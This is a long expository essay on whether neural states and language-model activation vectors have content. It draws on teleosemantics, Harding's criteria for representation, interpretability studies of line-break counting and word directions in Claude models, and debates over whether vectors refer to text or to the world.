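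### Minds that aim at things without describing them

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Egan. They argue that basic minds, such as those of animals without language, have no content, and that content appears only with social practices. A correlation can't be true or false, and they doubt that giving it a biological function changes that. The *hard problem of content* is their name for the task of explaining where truth and falsity come from.

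Some philosophers, quoted by Mann and Pain (2021) in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, claim that "basic minds target, but do not contentfully represent", particular objects and states of affairs. They accept that natural selection can give an inner state the function of guiding an animal's responses to something, and that the state can fail to perform this function, but they deny that such a state represents things as being a certain way.

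Mann and Pain reply that Millikan never explained content as correlation plus function. On her theory, the consumer's function determines the rule that gives a bee's dance its content. Correlation may explain how the bees follow that rule, but it doesn't make a dance true or false.

Hutto and Myin also require that a state with content present its object in a particular way, as when someone thinks of the same planet as the morning star or the evening star. They say biology can't settle which way a state presents its object. Mann and Pain answer that Millikan's theory doesn't need ways of presenting things, and that she explains such cases differently. *Situated Neural Representations* makes the related point that a clause such as "that the cat is on the mat" is a poor way to express what most neural states represent, because those states don't enter into the inferences that sentences do.

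Hutto and Myin also complain that even if an inner state had content, the content would play no causal role, which is the content causation problem again. Rupert replies with Dretske's distinction between what *triggers* a movement and what *structures* the process that leads to it. In the mouse's case, the firing of its reward-zone cells triggers the licking, whatever caused them to fire. But the mouse's brain came to connect those cells with licking because, during training, they fired in the place where licking brought sugar water. The relation between the cells and that place explains why their firing leads to licking rather than running on.

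Hutto and Myin could accept this history and still deny that it produces content. The disagreement would then be about what counts as content. If content is a condition that a target may or may not meet, the mouse's brain state has it, because the state is supposed to occur in the reward zone but occurred while the mouse was still in the middle of the track. The experiment doesn't show that the mouse has a way of thinking about the zone, which a stricter definition of content would also require.

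## Vectors in neural networks: finding the vehicle and its consumer

Neuroscientists can record only a small share of an animal's cells, and the currents and lasers they use to stimulate cells often affect others they did not mean to change. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can record every number a network computes, change any one of them exactly, and run the same input with and without the change. They still have to work out which numbers together form a vehicle and what, if anything, uses them.

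### From tokens to vectors

A language model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. Suppose the text so far is "The station is behind the". At the first layer, the vector for the last word encodes little more than the word itself. In later layers, components called *attention heads* add information from earlier positions, for example that the sentence is about a station, and other components transform what is already there. At the end, a fixed calculation turns the final vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a high score for "bakery" makes it a likely next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the vector at each position as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

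Engineers tend to call any such vector a "representation", whatever it does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that engineers sometimes use "feature" to mean a part of the network and sometimes to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content, so "we found a feature" could report a discovery about either.

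### Units, directions and curves

The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a single unit, one number in the list. Early work on networks that classify images suggested that some units stood for red and others for vertical edges. In larger networks, a unit rarely stands for just one thing, and many researchers now think the usual vehicle is a *direction*, which a later layer can read by taking a weighted sum of many units.

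Suppose a layer has two units, and a later layer multiplies the first unit's activation by 0.6 and the second's by 0.8, then adds the results. For the state (3, 4), the sum is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. For (4, −3), it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Both units are far from zero in both states, but the later layer gets a strong signal from the first state and none from the second.

Directions also let a network represent more properties than it has units. For example, three arrows of length 1 can start from the same point on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. Each arrow stands for a property, and the state is the sum of the arrows for the properties that are present. If only the first property is present, the reading along its arrow is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, so a later layer that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If two properties are present, their readings are 0.5 each and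 the third is −1, so the layer is still right. But if all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. This arrangement, called *superposition*, therefore works best when few of the properties occur together.

Representing a quantity with many ordered values may require a curve instead. Each value then has its own point on the curve, somewhat as each temperature has its own height in a thermometer's mercury column.

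The whole vector is also a candidate, but it carries information about many properties at once, so calling it the vehicle for one of them doesn't identify which differences matter. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), prefers a larger vehicle, the set of vectors that a network produces across all the inputs for a task. She argues that one vector is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, which must also cover the alternative vectors.

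Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we shouldn't expect a network to have only one kind of vehicle, since a language contains both words and sentences. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Automated searches for directions find a few coarse ones or many fine ones, depending on the researcher's settings, and Williams and colleagues suggest choosing whichever set helps with the question at hand. That seems right except when two of the fine directions have the same effect on everything later in the network. In that case they are one vehicle for the network, even if separating them is useful to a researcher.

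### A number that nothing reads

Suppose a layer's state is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*). The first number, *a*, is 2 when a sentence has a plural subject and −2 when the subject is singular. The second, *b*, is 1 when the sentence is in the past tense and −1 when it is in the present. The next layer computes 3*b* + 1.

Neural network researchers call a decoder a *probe*. A probe trained on *a* can tell singular from plural without error. For a plural subject in the past tense, the state (*a*, *b*) is (2, 1) and the output is 3*b* + 1 = 4. If a researcher changes *a* from 2 to −2, the output is still 4. If she changes *b* from 1 to −1, the output falls to −2. So the next layer uses the information about tense, but the information about number has no consumer.

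The probe could mislead a researcher into thinking that the network uses what the probe found. Changing a single number can also mislead her, by making her miss information that the network does use. Suppose the state contains a third number, *c*, that is always a copy of *a*, and the next layer reads *c* instead of *a*. The network then gets the information about singular and plural from *c*. A researcher whose probe has found *a* could change it, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that information.

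### Harding's criteria

Harding turns these considerations into three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property, each with its own test.

| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property from vectors that were not in its training data |
| Use | The network uses that information to perform its task | Removing the information makes the output worse in the expected way |
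| Misrepresentation | A vector can be wrong about the property | In a case where the network fails, correcting the information improves the output |

For the first test, a probe's average error gives a minimum for how much information the vectors carry. The error is measured as cross-entropy, a standard measure that penalises confident wrong answers. If half of all sentences have plural subjects, the initial uncertainty about number is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits. A very powerful probe may learn the answers itself. One safeguard is to assign the labels at random and reject any type of probe that still succeeds, since it can only have memorised them.

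The second test is harder because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. To guard against hidden copies of the information, the intervention has to make *every* plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. In practice, a researcher can only try a sample of probes.

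The output also has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose that after "The man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes information about number, the two should end up at about 50% each. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has probably affected tense but not number.

To illustrate the third test, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher adjusts the vector until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the target was the word's part of speech in this sentence, the content was *verb*, and the use was an error. Copying in a vector from another sentence would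 be a weaker test, because BERT may have misrepresented that sentence too.

Earlier studies of the board game Othello also combined probes with interventions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves and used probes to recover the position of the discs from its activations. When they altered the activations to fit a different board, the moves the model predicted changed. Their successful probes were non-linear, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked if they classified discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white.

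Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. They are weaker than the four tests for a consumer. In the network with two numbers, *b* could meet all three criteria even though the next layer only multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, which makes that layer a relay, like the kidneys. Finding out whether a vehicle has a more active consumer requires tracing what later components do with it.

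### Keeping count of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, such as many old emails and court rulings. A person can see the edge of the page, but the model receives only tokens, without their lengths. It has to work out how long the current line is, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

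The team rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. In the team's main example, the maximum is 50 characters. The current line has reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop. That would make 52, so the line has to break, and the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

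A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly from the vectors after an early layer (R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). But when the team averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve rather than along a single direction, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. An automatic search also found ten directions that each became active on one stretch of the line, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, much as place cells fire on one stretch of track. The curve and the ten directions describe the same vehicle, because the strengths of the two or three directions active at any moment give a position on the curve.

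A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. In it, every count and every line width has a place on the same circle, at two degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees, and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. Rotating all the counts by 16 degrees moves the count of 42 onto the width of 50, and a count of 72 onto a width of 80. A component that does this and then measures how well count and width line up will respond most strongly when eight characters are left, however wide the lines are. Multiplying the count and width as plain numbers wouldn't work, because the product is 2,100 (42 × 50) with eight characters left but 2,400 (30 × 80) with fifty left.

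Claude has several attention heads, called *boundary heads*, that work roughly like this. Their weights rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the heads use different rotations and together cover the range. Later components compare the space left with the length of the likely next word.

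The team tested this account by intervening. Erasing the six dimensions from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the count by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average vector for another count, *c*:

new vector = old vector − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*_c

They made the change at the last two words, in three neighbouring layers, and kept the two counts six characters apart so that the counts would be consistent. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

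The vehicle is a position on the curve, and the target is the length of the current line so far. The consumer is the boundary heads and the components after them. They meet the tests for a consumer far better than the kidneys do, because the effect of a given count depends on the line width and the next word. For example, with eight characters left, "aluminum" has to go on a new line but "tin" does not.

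The content appears to be a number of characters rather than a number of tokens. The heads that produce the count first multiply the number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters. They then correct the result according to whether the tokens are longer or shorter than usual, which would serve no purpose if the count were only of tokens. The content is probably approximate. Even probes trained to pick out the precise count typically miss by about five characters, so *about 42* may describe the content better than *42*.

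The team also found a way to make the model miscount. In records of changes to computer code, the symbol @@ marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break attend to this symbol instead. When the team inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model became worse at predicting the line break. The team tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly came from code.

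This looks like misrepresentation. When asked which of two lines was shorter, the model gave answers that suggest it counted only from the @@. Counting this way is useful in code, but here the target is the whole line and the content fits only part of it. To complete the case, one could apply Harding's test by restoring the vector for the true count and checking whether the line break comes back.

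Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. Researchers have to choose what a probe looks for, and they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also didn't expect the model to store the line width only at line breaks. Their result is also limited to one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to models that anyone can download, and finds that size alone does not determine how well they place line breaks.

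### Representation or a very large table

Some critics hold that language models only memorise text and look up likely continuations, with an element of chance. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representation drives at least some of what they do. On his account, an internal state represents a property if four conditions hold:

1. The state carries information about the property.
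2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the property, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
4. The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

He claims only that meeting all four conditions is enough for something to count as a representation, not that every representation has to meet them. The third condition most clearly separates representation from look-up, because a table of memorised cases fails on any case it doesn't contain.

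The line breaks seem to support him. The model may well have memorised some famous passages, but a passage has different breaks at each of the 28 widths, so remembering the words isn't enough to place the breaks. A different table, with an entry for every combination of count, line width and length of the next word, would work, but the model would first have to work out the count to find the right entry. The table would therefore be a consumer of the count, not an alternative to it.

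Yetman ties representation to robust behaviour, whereas Shea ties it to success. Yetman argues that someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to say that he has no map. This is a good objection to requiring success on every use. It is less of a problem for Millikan, who requires only that such things have sometimes been used successfully in the past, as maps have.

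### A format that many processes can read

The boundary heads use the count for a fairly narrow purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) looks for vehicles that many different processes can use. It deals mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model.

The researchers began with words the model is in a position to say. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change to a layer's activations would affect the chance of the model outputting that token, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gives one direction for each token. Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

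In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the activity along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby".

By itself this isn't surprising, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. In a more informative test, they split the model's full vector for a concept into the part that these word directions could express and the remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it with the corresponding part for another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder did so in only 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers also held the word directions fixed so that later layers could not copy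 the concept back into them.

A probe might well find the concept in the remainder, which is more than nine-tenths of the vector, but the processes that produce the model's report hardly use the remainder. Another experiment suggests that other processes may use it. The model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the model was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the direction for the word "adjective" was not among the most active. When it was asked what *part of speech* came next, that direction became active while the model was still reading. The model used the grammatical information both times, so there seem to be two vehicles, one that serves prediction and another that the model can also use to answer questions about grammar.

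The wider the range of consumers, the more a state's effects depend on context. When the researchers added the "lightning" direction to the activations for a user's message, the model wrote "lightning" only when it came to report what thought it had detected. The model could still write fluently with all these word directions suppressed, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. The method is limited to concepts that have single-token names.

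### When an intervention proves too little

An intervention can put a network into a state that it would never enter by itself. On the circle of counts, 10 characters is at 20 degrees and 100 characters is at 200 degrees, so they lie on opposite sides. If a researcher tries to write in a count of 55 by averaging the two vectors, she gets the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no count. The model's behaviour after that is little evidence of how it uses counts.

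Gurnee and colleagues reduced this risk by substituting averages of vectors that the model had produced. The intervention still creates an unusual combination, such as a count of 30 at the end of a line whose words add up to 42. Harding points out that odd effects can build up over many layers, and that other components may compensate for a change and hide its effect. She suggests, among other things, checking the effect on each following layer in turn. Researchers can also compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

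Matching a network with an algorithm, such as "subtract the count from the width and compare the result with the next word", raises another difficulty. Researchers look for a mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, and check that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Most studies allow only linear mappings. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues argued that without a restriction of this kind, researchers could match almost any network with any algorithm.

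A simple example shows roughly why. Suppose a network with random weights gives every sentence a different vector. A mapping could list all the vectors and label each one "singular" or "plural". For each intervention, it could also list a vector that happens to make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The match would be perfect, but it would come from the list rather than the network. The tank gauge had the same problem, since any pairing of heights with levels preserved some structure.

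Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss information that a network uses in some other form, but if they allow every mapping, finding one that works is no evidence that the network uses the information.

Looking for the consumer partly solves this problem, because the mapping should be one that the components reading the vehicle could compute. A boundary head can rotate two vectors and measure how well they line up, so a mapping of that kind is a serious hypothesis about what the head uses, and Gurnee and colleagues could check it against the head's weights. The restriction is weaker when the proposed consumer is the entire rest of the network, because many layers together can compute very complicated functions.

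### The next layer, the training process or the reader

Researchers who probe a model are outside consumers of its vectors, and their use doesn't explain what the vectors did before anyone probed them. The hiker who asks a chatbot for directions uses its words without seeing its vectors. Neither the researchers nor the hiker is the consumer that explains where Claude breaks a line.

The next layer is a better candidate for the consumer, and Harding suggests treating it as the consumer in tests. But the two often don't match exactly. Most of the next layer's components may not use a particular vehicle, and components much further on can also read it, since every layer adds to the same shared memory. For the character count, the consumer is a small group of heads and the components that depend on them.

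Training plays a different part, closer to that of the natural selection that shaped the bees. During training, a procedure compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The procedure responds to activations, but it determines how the weights should change, not whether the present line should break. It stops when training ends, while the boundary heads go on reading the count. The heads are there because lining up counts with widths made the model better at predicting text, and this history gives them a function.

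Harding notes that the comparison gets harder with current models. They go through several stages of training with different goals, and they can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. If a user makes up a rule for sorting words, gives three examples and asks for a fourth, the model's training didn't select any vector for following that rule. Perhaps training selected a more general mechanism for following examples, and the vectors get their function from it, as a chameleon's new pattern does from its pigment mechanism.

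## Vectors in neural networks: whether they are about text or about the world

When Claude 3.5 Haiku places a line break, it uses a vector that is about text: the length of the current line. Other vectors seem to be about things outside the text. Suppose a language model receives the sentence "She changed trains in Warsaw", and one of its activation vectors takes a value that occurs only when a sentence mentions Warsaw. The vector may be about the city or only about the word.

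### Four candidates

At least four things could be the vector's target, and each makes something different count as a mistake.

| Target | What a mistake would be |
|---|---|
| The token in the sentence | The sentence contains "Warsaw", but the vector is the usual one for "Moscow" |
| The way texts use the word | Writers mostly use "Warsaw" near "Poland", but the vector groups it with words they use near "Russia" |
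| The next token | The vector makes "on" the likeliest continuation, but the text continues with "and" |
| The city | Warsaw lies at 21 degrees east, but the vector puts it at 31 |

A linear probe can't show whether a model's vectors are about text or about the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places from the activations of language models. The models may contain a map, but a probe for locations might also succeed on a model that had only learned which names go together. Writers presumably mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones, so the uses of city names would have a layout rather like that of the cities.

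On the three-part analysis, what a vector is about depends on what later layers use it for and what must be true for that use to succeed. Later layers use it to produce text, so whether it is about text or about the world depends on what makes that text successful, which is the point in dispute.

### The case for text only

Engineers first train a model to predict real text, in a stage called *pre-training*. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that after "The capital of Poland is", the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8 and "Kraków" 0.05. If the text continues with "Warsaw", the penalty is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.3 bits. If a confused pupil wrote "Kraków" instead, the penalty is about 4.3 bits, and pre-training makes the false answer more probable.

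The city itself plays no part in this calculation. If vectors get their content from past successes, and the only successes were correct predictions of text, then the vectors seem to be about tokens and patterns of tokens. Bender and Koller argued for a similar conclusion with a thought experiment about an octopus that knew about coconuts only through messages that mentioned them.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer is as good a prediction of what people write as it was before, but it is now wrong about Poland. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on which task it is performing, and we can't determine that from the answer alone.

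The text-only argument assumes without justification that a vector is about whatever training rewards. Natural selection rewards frogs only for leaving offspring, but a frog's visual state is about prey rather than its offspring, because catching prey was a means to leaving offspring. Similarly, a vector could be about a city if representing the city accurately was a means to predicting text.

### How a vector could be grounded

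*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) adapts a puzzle about symbols that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words, never to the things the words are about. Vectors are less arbitrary than symbols, since words with similar uses get nearby vectors, but vectors too might be connected only with one another. The *vector grounding problem* is to explain how vectors could be about things in the world without depending on someone's interpretation.

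"Grounding" has several meanings, including the link between words and sensory experience and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, matters here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

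The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must have the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying this information.

Models trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who have dealt with the world wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. But Williams argues that the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. This matters less for the location of a city, because what people write about where Warsaw is remains a good guide even when they are writing from somewhere else.

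The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from any *ultimate* functions it performs by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They look for training that could have given a model ultimate functions.

### Training on human judgements

Before releasing a chatbot, engineers usually train the model further on human preferences. People compare two answers to a question, and a procedure makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. Suppose the judges care only about accuracy, and the model has given two answers to the question of where the Polish parliament meets, "in Warsaw" and "in Kraków". The judges look it up and prefer "in Warsaw". If the parliament had met in Kraków, they would have preferred the other answer, and the procedure would have adjusted the weights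 to favor that one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training selects internal states for carrying information about the world, because carrying it helps the model produce true answers. Carrying that information thereby becomes the states' function. A model with such states can still produce made-up answers, because a state can fail to perform its function.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion. In pre-training, it makes no difference whether a probable continuation is false, whereas human judges reject false answers because they are false. After the imaginary move to Kraków, "Warsaw" would therefore still count as a success for a model that had only been pre-trained, but as a failure for one that judges had trained to answer truthfully.

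The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Judges go by what they believe, so if they share a mistake, the procedure rewards it, much as pre-training rewards the pupil's "Kraków". And most pre-training texts that name the capital name Warsaw because it is the capital. But to predict a novel, a lie or a pupil's essay well, a model has to reproduce the falsehoods in it, so success in pre-training often doesn't require truth. With careful judges, false answers succeed and true ones fail only where the judges are wrong. On Millikan's theory, that is a reason to say that truth explains the successes, at least on subjects the judges checked.

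It is less clear that preference training selected any particular vector. The Warsaw vector probably existed before this training, and these training methods usually include a constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The vector might have survived only because the training left it alone. Showing that the training gave the vector a function would require evidence that the training would have weakened it if it hadn't helped the model give true answers.

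Another objection, from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, is that models were already impressive before anyone trained them on preferences. He finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether they have aboutness. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that aboutness and impressiveness are separate, because many simple organisms have states that are about something, and a system could do impressive things without such states.

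The reply raises the same question as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023): could language models be just as successful without referential grounding? Perhaps they could if success means writing fluently, but if it means answering correctly, the relation between the model's states and the world helps explain that success, just as the accuracy of the hiker's memory helps explain how she reached the station.

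### Whether prediction alone is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can also produce states about the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a model may need fewer resources if it keeps track of the situation. Suppose a model has to predict statements about which of any two cities is further north, or how far apart they are. For 1,000 cities, a table of distances needs 499,500 entries, one for each pair. Storing each city's latitude and longitude takes only 2,000 numbers, and the model can calculate every distance and north-south comparison from them. Pressure to predict well with limited resources therefore favours the coordinates.

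That makes it likely that some models contain coordinates or something like them, and the frog example suggests that the coordinates could be about the cities even though training rewarded only predictions. Williams agrees that this is possible, since a model might predict what a writer with poor geography will say by starting from a country's actual capital and then moving its answer away from the truth. But he points out that it might also go directly from the uses of country names to the uses of city names, with no step that has the function of matching the facts.

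The best evidence comes from the model trained on Othello moves, whose predictions changed when researchers altered its internal record of the board. But a board game is an unusually favourable case, because the moves in a correct transcript determine the position of every disc. Texts about a parliament can stay the same after it relocates. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are special, and claim only that prediction may ground some states in limited domains.

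On this account, two models with exactly the same weights can differ in what their states represent. One model could have gone through pre-training and then preference training, while the other reached the same weights by coincidence after pre-training alone. The two would give the same answers to every question, yet a state that owes its content to preference training in the first model would lack that content in the second. This is odd, but anyone who accepts the historical answer to Swampman should expect it. It means that researchers can't find out what a vector is about from the network alone, because they also need to know how the network was trained.

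### When a matching layout matters

Williams asks what would follow if content depended on structure, so that vectors represented cities partly because the relations among the vectors matched the relations among the cities. Such matches are easy to find, so he requires, as Shea does, that the system *exploit* the match. This means that later processing is sensitive to the relations among the vectors and that the system's success depends on the match.

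There is some evidence of sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the models add a particular vector, and the likely output changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added that vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it made the right city more probable without changing the answer. Still, the same step in the space of vectors seems to lead from many countries to their capitals.

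The step from a country's vector to its capital's might match the relation between the two places, or it might match how writers pair their names. To find out which, researchers need cases where these differ. Williams suggests that writers may pair "Australia" with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust the vectors so that the step from Australia leads closer to either Canberra or Sydney, and see which change helps the model more over a range of tasks. A change helps a model that has only been pre-trained if it makes the model's predictions more accurate, and it helps a model trained to give true answers if the model then gives more of them.

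Yida Chen and colleagues came close to such a test in 2023. They found directions in two models that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so the right measure was the accuracy of their predictions rather than the truth of their answers. The team also didn't compare the map with the pattern of word use. Their experiment shows that the models used something that varies with location, but doesn't show that what they used was about location.

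A vector can also pass the tests of several theories of representation while leaving open whether it is about text or the world. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have surveyed such theories and applied them to language models to ask whether the models have beliefs and desires. This kind of survey can show that a model probably contains representations. But the Warsaw vector carries information about both the word and the city, and its relations to other vectors may match both the map and the patterns of word use. It could therefore qualify as a representation under both an informational theory and a structural one without either theory determining which of the two it represents.

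### One picture of reality?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024. They observed that models' vectors become more alike as the models get larger and better, even when one model handles text and another images, and suggested that the models are converging on a picture of a single underlying reality. By similar reasoning, if models with different designs and training data all arranged cities in the same way, that might seem to show that they had found the arrangement in the world.

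The evidence comes from *kernel alignment*, a way of comparing models whose individual numbers mean nothing to each other. Researchers give both models the same inputs, or matching ones such as a picture and its caption. For each model, they calculate how similar its vectors are for every pair of inputs, for instance by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results:

*K*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) · *f*(*y*)

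Here *f*(*x*) is the model's vector for input *x*, and the full table of similarities is the model's *kernel*. The models are aligned to the extent that their tables agree. Take two tiny models and three cities:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Kraków | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Lima | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Each city's vector differs between the two models. But in both, the similarity is 0.96 for Warsaw and Kraków, −0.8 for Warsaw and Lima, and −0.6 for Kraków and Lima, so the models are perfectly aligned.

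In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that alignment doesn't determine what the vectors represent. The three similarities would be the same whether both models had learned where the cities are or how people write about them. Kernel alignment can't establish what would count as an error, because it doesn't measure what either model uses its vectors for. They think the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

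Alignment between a text model and an image model is harder to explain on the text-only view, since photographs contain no statistics about words. The most natural explanation is that both models reflect something their data share. That could be the world, or partly people's habits, since people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Either way, the alignment makes a match with the world more likely, but researchers would still have to show that a model uses the match.

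Some of the alignment may not be real. Landau and Keren report that a 2026 paper by Fabian Gröger and colleagues proves that opportunities for accidental correlation grow as models get larger. Suppose that each feature of a model has a 5% chance of matching some property by accident. With 20 independent features, the chance of at least one accidental match is about 64%, and with 200 it is almost 100%. Larger models could therefore look better aligned just because they have more features to compare. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for scale, much of the reported alignment disappeared. They interpret the smaller alignment that remained as convergence on local structures that matter for particular tasks, which they call the "Aristotelian" view.

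### Tools and real tasks

The text-only argument assumes that the model was trained only on text, which is no longer true of many systems. In a blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These systems learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's own parts and sequences of actions. Some of the resulting states persist because they help the robot achieve a certain result, so their success depends directly on the robot's surroundings.

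According to the post, giving a language model a body does not by itself make its vectors about the world. If engineers attach the model to a robot whose movements another system controls, the vectors keep the same history and so the same content. Adding cameras is not enough either, because a model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels.

The same distinction applies to software that uses tools, such as a program that books train journeys. If engineers train the program by rewarding itineraries that get travellers to Warsaw, Warsaw's location may explain why training keeps a vector that helps choose connections. No particular string of words is the right answer, so the argument that success depends only on text no longer applies. If the reward comes from a simulated timetable instead, success depends on the simulation, and it is again an open question whether the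 vector is about the world.

If engineers connect a booking tool only after training, the vector gains no new history. But its target may change, because the vector now helps determine which city a traveller goes to. The target of a chess table similarly changed when a programmer reused the program to print diagrams of a famous game. This is a reason to treat target and content separately. The phrase "referential grounding" makes that distinction easy to forget.

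Tool use also makes the vehicle harder to identify. A booking program may contain a language model, a file of notes and a planning component, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which of these has the content. More than one might. If the program writes Warsaw's coordinates in its notes and reads them later, both the note and the vector that the model computes from it are vehicles. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts. For example, the vector might group Warsaw with other cities in a way that helps the program plan journeys but that people have no word for. "Where Warsaw is" would then be only our nearest description of the vector's content.

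### A mistake about Warsaw

Suppose that a model's training included tasks, or judgements by people with maps, that rewarded true answers about places. A probe suggests that its vector puts Warsaw at 31 degrees east instead of 21. Berlin is at about 13.4 degrees. At this latitude one degree of longitude is about 68 kilometres, and the sun sets four minutes earlier for each degree further east. If later layers use the vector, the model's answers should therefore go wrong in a particular way:

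| Question | Correct answer | Answer with Warsaw at 31 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| How far is Warsaw from Berlin? | About 520 km | About 1,200 km |
| How much earlier does the sun set there than in Berlin? | About 30 minutes | About 70 minutes |
| Is it east or west of Minsk (28 degrees east)? | West | East |

If the model gave all three wrong answers, a single wrong location would explain them. A mispredicted word in one answer would not explain why the others were wrong by matching amounts.

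Researchers could then move the vector to 21 degrees and leave everything else alone, as Harding's third criterion requires. If all three answers improved, we could say that the target was Warsaw's actual location, the content was a location 10 degrees too far east, and the consumer was the set of later components that computed the answers.

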